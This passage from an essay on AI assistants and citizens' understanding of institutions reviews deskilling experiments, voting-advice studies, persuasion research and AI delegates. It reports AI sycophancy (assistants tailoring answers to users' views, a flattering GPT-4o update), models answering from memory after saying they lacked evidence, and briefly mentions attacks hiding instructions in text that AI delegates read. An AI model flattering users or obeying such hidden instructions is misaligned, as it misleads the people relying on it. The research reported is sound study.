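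Most of these scores measure skill, but Liu and colleagues also counted how often people gave up on a problem, which better reflects willingness to try. In the first experiment, people who had used AI skipped 20 per cent of the final problems and the others skipped 11 per cent. In the second, the figures were 10 and 7 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Payment didn't depend on right answers, and some people may just have been annoyed at losing the sidebar.

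One likely reason the undergraduates gained when the others lost is how they used their time. Everyone had up to 35 minutes, and students with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes designed the experiment this way to find out how much people learn from a fixed amount of study. But citizens don't study for a fixed time, and a voter who gets through a ballot measure in six minutes instead of an hour is unlikely to spend the other 54 on the same measure, so the undergraduates' gain probably overstates what she would learn.

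What people ask for also matters. In the second fractions experiment, the 61 per cent who said they mainly wanted answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems alone, while those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent. Among the undergraduates, the gains faded for those who had the AI write for them. In both cases people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to begin with. A field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students, which Riva and colleagues also review, avoids this problem because the researchers chose the tool. Unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor raised marks in practice sessions by 48 per cent but lowered them by 17 per cent in an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions mostly prevented the loss.

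Studies have found mixed results. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) pools ten studies of programming courses and finds a small average benefit of 0.14 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.47. Some of those courses let students keep the AI during the test, which would hide any loss of skill.

People may also fail to notice how little they are learning. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), participants who had received AI help rated their success in a later unaided round higher than people who never had it, but they did not reliably do better. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tried to correct such misjudgements in an experiment with 704 people. Between fraction exercises, some participants saw how much help they had asked for and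 what that meant for their practice. Seeing this feedback roughly halved their odds of asking for a full answer and raised their odds of success in the unaided test by about half.

Maier and colleagues also offered some people ten points for a right answer they had mostly worked out themselves, but only one if they had asked for the solution. They found no sign that this changed either result. If people skip practice because the benefit doesn't justify the effort, the points should have helped, though the reward may have been too small. The feedback did work, which suggests that many participants hadn't realised what they were missing. This is closer to Friedman's explanation of ignorance than to Downs's.

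### Clinics, surveys and calculators

The most widely circulated evidence is weaker because it comes from surveys rather than randomized experiments. In one survey of 666 people, those who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking. Riva and colleagues report that in another survey of 319 knowledge workers, people who trusted AI more reported thinking less critically, while people who trusted themselves more reported thinking more critically. People who dislike thinking hard may well use AI more, which would produce the same pattern even if AI had no effect.

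*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) has much more data, covering millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared. Students spent less time on problems and learned less from them. The study compares problems that students could easily hand to a chatbot with problems they couldn't, and supervised work with unsupervised work. These comparisons are more convincing than a survey, but other changes in those years could still have affected the groups differently.

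The most discussed case of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. After clinics introduced AI that points out growths, doctors found at least one growth in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4 per cent before. That is a drop of six percentage points, or about a fifth, not 6 per cent as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) lists three objections: the study covered only 19 doctors, the patients seen before and after the AI was introduced differed in ways that affect how many growths they have, and the number of growths found per examination did not fall significantly.

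Evidence on older tools mostly suggests that they help people's thinking rather than harm it. Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' skills. They also cite a review of 57 studies with over 400,000 older adults, in which people who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. The second finding is weak evidence, since people whose memory is failing tend to stop using computers. The calculator studies are harder to dismiss, and anyone who expects AI to erode people's abilities should explain why its effect would differ from that of calculators.

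One explanation, which Margondai and colleagues treat as a hypothesis, is that a student using a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, whereas a chatbot can make that decision too. If this is right, a citizen loses little by having an assistant look up an error rate, but loses more by having it decide that the error rate is what matters. Teachers also chose when pupils could use calculators, whereas voters use assistants without that supervision.

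### Whose learning there is to lose

Advice can replace only effort that people would otherwise have made. In the treatment example, if the doctor had less than about 44 per cent as much at stake and the tests cost the same, she would never have tested anyone, so the advice could only have improved her decisions. A 1 in 60 million chance of deciding an election reduces a selfish voter's stake by far more than that. Someone who reads about politics for enjoyment has no reason to stop because she has used a chatbot to decide how to vote. BallotBot's users lost their advantage after a week, but even they did not fall behind.

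The danger to ordinary citizens shouldn't be dismissed completely, for two reasons. First, in Martinelli's model, millions of voters who each learn a tiny amount can together make a good choice, so small losses of learning could matter too. However, a voter who follows a decent assistant will normally be right more often than the barely informed voters in the model. Second, people with a private problem contribute to public knowledge. A claimant who has been refused may post a question online, visit an advice charity or write to her member of parliament. If an assistant settles her case at home, the charity has one fewer case to help it notice a pattern. Assistants might also lead more people to complain, though, because they make letters so easy to write.

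The greater risk is probably that the few people everyone else relies on, such as journalists, benefit officials and campaigners, will investigate less. They do enough investigation for good AI advice to replace some of it, and one abandoned inquiry leaves thousands of readers or claimants uninformed. This is an inference from the theoretical models. The experiments involved students, programmers and online volunteers, so the closest comparisons are with other professions.

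Those comparisons suggest that experience protects people. Riva and colleagues describe a three-month field experiment with 133 patent lawyers, in which AI improved the drafts of junior lawyers more than those of senior ones. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than those who had not, while juniors showed no average gain. Customer-support agents kept part of their improvement when their assistant broke down. However, *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) cites a year-long study in which cancer specialists became more productive early on but gradually lost expertise. If reporters resemble the patent lawyers, investigative journalism is safe for now, but newspapers may struggle to train new reporters.

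The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion from an AI system when correcting it took extra work. An official reviewing flagged claims who can accept a flag with one click, but has to write a paragraph to overrule it, has the same reason to let a mistake stand. An agency could remove that reason by requiring a paragraph for either decision.

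Journalists have a stronger motive to keep investigating, because an answer that any reader can get from a chatbot isn't news. The motive is weakest when a story is only just worth a reporter's time. Suppose a local paper's only reporter would spend a day investigating a council's fraud model because it might reveal a scandal. She first asks an assistant to search the published audits for serious bias. It correctly finds none, so she writes about something else, and nobody discovers that flagged claimants wait three weeks for their money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions "reliance drills", in which organisations test whether their staff depend too much on AI. An editor could run one by occasionally having a reporter pursue a story that was dropped because of an assistant's answer.

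## Whether an AI assistant can understand institutions on a citizen's behalf

An editor can run such drills because she knows what a finished investigation looks like, but most citizens have nothing to compare an assistant's answer with. The woman in Los Angeles County who asked Claude whom to vote for was practising delegated comprehension, which means relying on another agent to understand an institution for you and tell you what to conclude or do. If this works, rational ignorance does much less harm, because a voter can stay ignorant and still act as if she had studied. Whether it works depends partly on what the voter needs the understanding for.

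### What citizens use understanding for

A voter choosing between parties mostly needs the right answer. If an assistant correctly tells her which party would treat claimants better, her vote does as much good as the vote of a neighbour who spent 20 hours reading. She doesn't need to be able to explain her choice afterwards. The assistant does need to know what she cares about, though, and she may not have worked that out herself.

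Someone contesting a decision can also largely rely on an assistant's understanding, much as people have long hired lawyers to understand the law for them. If an assistant finds that the department counted a claimant's March wages twice, she needs that finding and the payslip, but she doesn't need to understand how the whole benefits system works. She must still supply facts that only she knows, and at a hearing she may face a question that the assistant didn't foresee.

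Monitoring those in power is harder to delegate to an AI assistant, because somebody has to think of the question first. A chatbot could correctly explain a three-week delay to ten thousand claimants in separate private conversations without anyone noticing that the delays had a common cause. A citizen could ask her assistant to watch the department and report anything important, which is more than most people do now. But she would then depend on its judgement of what is important, and if a minister offered an excuse, she would have to ask the assistant again to know whether it was a good one.

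Delegation works worst for informed consent. A surgeon understands an operation far better than the patient does but still has to explain the risks, because the patient is the one who accepts them. Suppose a hospital asks a woman whether a company may train a model on her records, and her assistant correctly predicts that she would say yes and agrees for her. The hospital then knows that she would have consented, but she hasn't consented. She could authorise the assistant in advance, as people do with a power of attorney, but she would have to understand what she was authorising.

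### What one person can learn by being told

Many philosophers think that testimony, or learning from what others say, passes on knowledge more easily than understanding. In a 2009 article on moral testimony, Alison Hills imagines a woman named Eleanor who enjoys eating meat but begins to have doubts about it. Instead of thinking it through, Eleanor asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Even if she now knows that it is wrong, she doesn't understand why. For Hills, understanding consists of abilities, such as following an explanation, putting it in one's own words, and working out what would follow if the facts were slightly different. Linda Zagzebski has similarly argued that a teacher can't give a student understanding, but can only set up conditions in which the student may acquire it.

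Robodebt shows why these abilities matter. Someone who had learned from an assistant that income averaging was unlawful would know to object to her debt. If she also understood what was wrong with averaging, she could recognise the same fault years later in a scheme that averaged rent or working hours, without having to ask.

Citizens already rely on experts for nearly everything. Nobody thinks a patient is irresponsible for taking an antibiotic without knowing how it kills bacteria. Zagzebski defends this kind of reliance in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. She argues that if a person concludes, after careful thought, that someone else is more likely to get the truth, she should believe what that authority believes instead of mixing it with her own guesses. The person still thinks for herself, because she is the one who decides to defer.

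This seems right, so a lack of understanding isn't enough to condemn the use of assistants. But a person who defers to an authority needs good reason to think it more reliable than she is. Doctors pass examinations, can lose their licences, and work among colleagues who may notice their mistakes. An assistant has a comparable record only on subjects where somebody has tested it.

Many political questions also have no expert answer. An assistant may be able to estimate how many more frauds a lower fraud-detection threshold would catch and how many more honest people it would delay, but someone still has to decide how many delays are acceptable to catch one fraud. The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that citizens should choose a society's aims and leave the means to specialists. That is difficult when an agency presents the threshold as a technical setting, because voters may not see that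 it involves a choice of aims.

People can also come to rely on an assistant more than they intended. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) distinguishes delegation from belief offloading. A person who delegates has the AI collect arguments for and against a policy but makes the decision herself. In belief offloading, she adopts a belief because of what the AI wrote, acts on it, and keeps using it in later reasoning. In the paper's political example, a citizen asks an AI whether a policy is justified, feels better informed, repeats the AI's framing to other people, and eventually adopts the values behind it.

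The paper analyses a concept and doesn't measure how often this happens. Its three conditions would also fit someone who gets her opinions from a newspaper. Guingrich and colleagues answer that an AI composes a view its user would not have reached alone, whereas ordinary testimony passes on a belief that somebody already holds. But newspaper editorial writers also compose views. The number of people affected is probably a more important difference. Guingrich and colleagues point out that millions of people use the same few systems, so an update to one of them could shift many beliefs in the same direction. If the woman in Los Angeles County had forgotten Claude's reasons by the next morning, she may have offloaded very little, but her vote still counted.

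### Gemini's advice to 6,022 German voters

In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, William Atkinson and Paul Saproza tested a simple kind of delegation, in which a voter states her views and the AI names a party. They used a survey in which people who had voted in Germany's 2025 federal election placed themselves on scales from 1 to 11 on three issues (taxes and social services, immigration, and climate policy against economic growth) and rated the importance of each from 1 to 5. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash these numbers, but nothing about the person's age, class or party, and asked it to name the party each person should vote for.

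Atkinson and Saproza judged the advice by congruence, or how closely a voter and a party agree:

congruence with party j = −Σ wᵢ × |xᵢ − zᵢⱼ|

Here xᵢ is the voter's position on issue i, zᵢⱼ is the party's position according to a survey of political experts, and wᵢ is how important the issue is to the voter. Perfect agreement scores zero. Suppose a woman places herself at 8, 4 and 3 on the three issues and rates their importance 2, 5 and 3. A party at 6, 5 and 3 scores −(2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 3 × 0) = −9. A party at 8, 9 and 3 agrees with her on two issues but scores −25, because it is five points away on the issue she cares about most.

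Gemini named the party with the best score for just under 70 per cent of voters. Just over half would have moved to a closer party by following its advice, about a third had already voted for the party it named, and about 12 per cent would have done worse. The average gain was 7.84, equivalent to moving about one and a half points closer on a single issue of the highest importance. The predicted gain was 43 per cent larger for the people least interested in politics than for the most interested, and 32 per cent larger for the least educated than for the most educated.

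Uninterested voters' larger gain is encouraging, because they have the least reason to study the parties themselves. But the measure favours any adviser that considers only the three issues. It counts a voter as having chosen badly if she backed a party for its pension policy or because she distrusted another party's leader. Uninterested voters may gain more because they know less about the parties or because they vote for reasons outside the three issues, and the survey can't distinguish these explanations.

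Gemini's errors also favoured some parties over others. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29 per cent of the sample, compared with 19 per cent under the expert-based calculation and just under 15 per cent who said they had voted for it. It recommended the left-wing Die Linke to under 2 per cent instead of about 5, and hardly ever recommended BSW, a newer and smaller party. It usually chose a party on the correct side of politics, and most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people who were closer to the conservative CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP. Atkinson and Saproza could not establish the cause. The AfD may appear more often in Gemini's training data, or Gemini may place the parties differently from the experts.

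If a tenth of voters followed this advice, the AfD's national share would be about one percentage point higher than if they had followed the expert-based calculation. A skew can affect small parties even more. By the official count in 2025, BSW missed the 5 per cent threshold for seats by fewer than 10,000 votes. A voting advice application can be biased too, but Germany's Wahl-O-Mat publishes its method, so critics can check it for bias.

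### When the evidence is missing or unclear

Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, examined the more basic task of telling a voter where a party stands. They gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash a passage stating a party's position on an issue in the 2025 German or Dutch election, then altered the input in five ways. Three smaller AI models scored the answers on whether they represented the evidence accurately, avoided taking sides, and were only as certain as the evidence allowed. The table gives the average scores for Germany.

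| What the model received | Average score |
|---|---|
| A clear passage | 97% |
| A clear passage among similar but irrelevant ones | about 97% |
| An opposing party's position under the party's name | about 97% |
| No passage on the issue | 86% |
| A vague passage | 85% |
| Two passages that contradicted each other | 80% |

When the passage was missing, GPT-5.4 always declined to answer. Claude and Qwen almost always said they lacked the evidence, but often answered from memory anyway. Those answers matched the party's real position 93 per cent of the time for Claude and 79 per cent for Qwen. When the passage was vague, the models pointed this out only about 61 per cent of the time. When two German passages conflicted, GPT and Qwen often adopted the position in the first, but they didn't do this with Dutch passages. No person checked the AI judges' scores, so the differences between conditions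 are more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

Evidence about an algorithmic decision system is usually hard to assess. A claimant might ask whether AI picks Universal Credit claims for checking. An assistant that relied on the department's reply to parliament and ignored the later news report of a test could tell her that AI plays no part. It could not correct this error from memory, as Claude mostly did with party positions, because the department has published so little.

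### Whether the assistant is on the user's side

Lupia and McCubbins hold that a trustworthy speaker must know the answer and must also either share the listener's interests or face some outside check. An assistant that agrees with its user can easily seem to share her interests. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people like agreement. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that five leading assistants tended to fit their answers to the user's stated views, and that human raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer of this kind to a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much.

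Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) warn in *Position* that an assistant's tendency to please its user can make extreme views more extreme. Memory may add to the problem. Guingrich and colleagues expect that an assistant that draws on past conversations will give answers consistent with them, and that the user will pay most attention to whatever confirms her opinion. In the British trial, a flattering GPT-4o did no measurable harm to people's factual beliefs, though the sessions were short. An assistant trained to please might still help a claimant write an appeal instead of telling her, as a good friend would, that it was hopeless.

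An assistant can also argue for whatever its operator wants. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how well 19 models could change the opinions of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement out of 100 before and after a conversation with a model instructed to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The average effect was 9.4 points, compared with people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. After a month, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

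Tailoring the argument to the person added less than a point. Supplying a lot of information worked much better. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence were 27 per cent more persuasive than models simply told to persuade, but less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62 per cent of them were accurate. Under other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78 per cent were accurate. The false claims don't seem to be why people were persuaded, since telling a model to make things up didn't help. Perhaps a model that has to produce so many claims runs out of accurate ones.

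Someone who can't check an assistant's claims can be misled, because she will naturally trust the assistant that seems to know most. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants and doubt that many people would sit through such conversations at home. Ordinary assistants also don't have instructions to change their users' politics, though users can't see what instructions an assistant has.

AI developers have political interests. In the New York primary, Anthropic backed the network that spent money to support Alex Bores, and OpenAI's president backed the one that spent money to oppose him. A voter who asked Claude or ChatGPT about Bores was using the product of a company with ties to one side. Those ties don't mean that either chatbot slanted its answers, but the voter would have had trouble finding out whether it did.

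Companies' stated policies are a weak safeguard. OpenAI announced before the 2024 American election that it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates, even to users who asked. Atkinson and Saproza found that the models they tried would usually recommend a party when pressed. Firmer refusals would protect people from skewed advice but would also withhold advice from the uninterested voters who seem to gain most from it.

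### How much checking it takes

A citizen could test an assistant before relying on it. If it errs 5 per cent of the time, the chance that it gets n randomly chosen questions right in a row is 0.95ⁿ. This first falls below 5 per cent at n = 59, so she needs 59 checks without an error to be 95 per cent confident that the assistant errs less than 5 per cent of the time. If one check turns up an error, she needs 93 checks in total, with no other errors. She needs 299 checks without an error to be equally confident that it errs less than 1 per cent of the time.

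At 20 minutes each, 59 checks take nearly 20 hours, as long as the man in Baltimore spent on his ballot before he used Claude. The checks also have to resemble the questions she will rely on the assistant to answer. She would learn little about how well it answers questions about a fraud model from 59 right answers about registration deadlines, and an update to the assistant could make her results obsolete. She needs another source for the right answer to each check, and she may not have one for the questions that matter most.

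Few people will do this, and many will use an assistant whether they trust it or not. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting*, many of the German users cited the lack of information about the chatbot's sources and training as a reason to distrust it, yet most were willing to use a similar one again.

The work makes sense if one organisation does it for everyone, as States United and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue do with voting rules. A welfare charity could run a similar test using a few hundred anonymised refusals whose appeal outcomes it already knows. It would have to repeat the test after each major update, but it could publish the results for every claimant in the country.

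### What no assistant can read

There are some questions no assistant can fully answer because the evidence isn't public. One is how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, studied in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's evidence included statistics on how Anthropic trains its models, test scores for unreleased models, internal forecasts and interviews with staff, according to its account quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier rate. It could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

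The missing evidence can change the conclusion. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. The public version put the speed-up below a factor of two, while the private version added that it could plausibly exceed two. METR's evaluators, who had read the private version, agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

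A citizen could have had the best available assistant summarize the public report flawlessly and still not have learned this. The same is true of the DWP's classified data on nationality. A better assistant helps only with what an institution discloses. Letting a trusted outsider see the rest is useful, but the public then depends on the outsider. An AI model might one day do that job by examining confidential records, answering one agreed question and keeping nothing else. The institution would still have to give it access, and somebody would have to verify that it had seen the real records.

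### When many voters follow one assistant

An assistant can improve each user's vote and still make the electorate less reliable. Suppose 1,001 voters choose between two options, and each is right 55 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The majority is then right about 99.9 per cent of the time. If 200 of them instead follow one assistant that is right 90 per cent of the time, the average voter's accuracy rises from 55 to 62 per cent, but the majority is right only about 90 per cent of the time. When the assistant is wrong, all 200 vote the wrong way, and the other 801 cast only about 441 right votes, fewer than the 501 needed for a majority.

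Even 91 followers would reduce the majority's accuracy to about 95 per cent. However, the example overstates the accuracy of voters without an assistant, because real voters' errors are seldom independent. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's example, shared evidence limited the majority's accuracy to about 75 per cent, however many people voted. Such an electorate would be more accurate if it followed the assistant.

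### Delegates that vote or deliberate

The most ambitious proposals would let software take part in decisions. In 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo proposed augmented democracy, in which each citizen has a software agent, or digital twin, that can represent her views on individual policies. Voters choose between parties' whole programmes partly because nobody has time to study every proposal, but a twin could consider each proposal separately.

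In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) tested whether language models can predict which policies people prefer. In an online experiment, 267 Brazilians had chosen between pairs of policies from the programmes of the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election. After training on data from half of the participants, the best of six models predicted 77 per cent of the other half's choices and the next best 70 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. The models usually did better than a rule which assumes that people always prefer the policies of the candidate on their own side.

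A twin that was right 77 per cent of the time would go against its owner's wishes on 23 proposals out of 100, and an owner who wasn't following the proposals wouldn't know which ones. The models were also more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for people with a college education than for those without. Newer models would surely do better. A twin trained on its owner's past choices should also be more accurate, because these models had to predict each person's choices from facts such as age, education and political orientation.

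Even an AI twin that perfectly predicted a rationally ignorant voter's choices would cast the same ignorant votes. To vote better than she does, the twin would have to estimate what she would want if she understood the proposal, and her past choices can't confirm that estimate. Researchers could test such estimates by having twins predict how a group's opinions will change over a weekend of briefings and discussion, then holding the event and comparing the predictions with the results.

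In some newer systems, the delegates also discuss issues. *Habermolt* (2026) presents a public platform on which an AI agent starts from a person's views and deliberates for her when she can't take part. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), which applies the idea of AI proxies to AI safety, cites earlier findings that agents assigned different political positions drift towards the underlying model's leanings as they debate, and that groups of agents develop biases that none of them shows alone. A million delegates built on one model could therefore share errors, much as the 200 followers did. Gudiño-Rosero also studies attacks in which someone tries to amplify some opinions or suppress others by hiding instructions in the text that such systems read.

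Enríquez and colleagues would not involve AI directly in formal decisions. They want it to summarise, translate and help people express themselves, because citizens change their minds and learn to justify their views only by taking part. This argument works well for people who would take part. But Downs gave reasons to think that most people won't, and their realistic alternative to an AI delegate is to rely on a party label or have no guide at all.

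Members of parliament are already supposed to understand bills on voters' behalf. Many do it badly, but rivals and journalists watch them, and voters can remove them. Gudiño-Rosero sees a similar protection in competition between AI providers, since people who can switch are harder to manipulate. But people switch when they notice bad service, and those who leave this work to an AI are no longer checking how well it is done.

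### Asking several assistants

Consulting more than one assistant is a much simpler safeguard. If three assistants are each right 90 per cent of the time and err independently, the majority is right 97 per cent of the time, and when all three agree on a yes-or-no question, they are right 99.9 per cent of the time. Variety would also help the electorate. If the 200 followers split evenly among five such assistants, the majority of the 1,001 voters would again be right about 99.9 per cent of the time.

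AI assistants learn from much of the same text and often find the same web pages. Elliot Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that, on one large set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Suppose three assistants are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, and all three share half of those errors. When they all agree, their answer is still wrong about 6 per cent of the time, but a user who assumed that their errors were independent would feel almost certain of it. Enríquez and colleagues note that people tend to treat related sources as if they were independent, which economists call correlation neglect.

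Some errors differ between models, as when GPT-5.4 declined to answer and Qwen guessed. A second assistant is most useful when it disagrees with the first, because the disagreement shows the user what to check. If asked about the DWP's model, however, assistants would probably all rely on the same official record and the same reply to parliament, and none could add facts the department had not disclosed. A welfare adviser who has seen forty refusals that month would therefore be a better second opinion than another chatbot.
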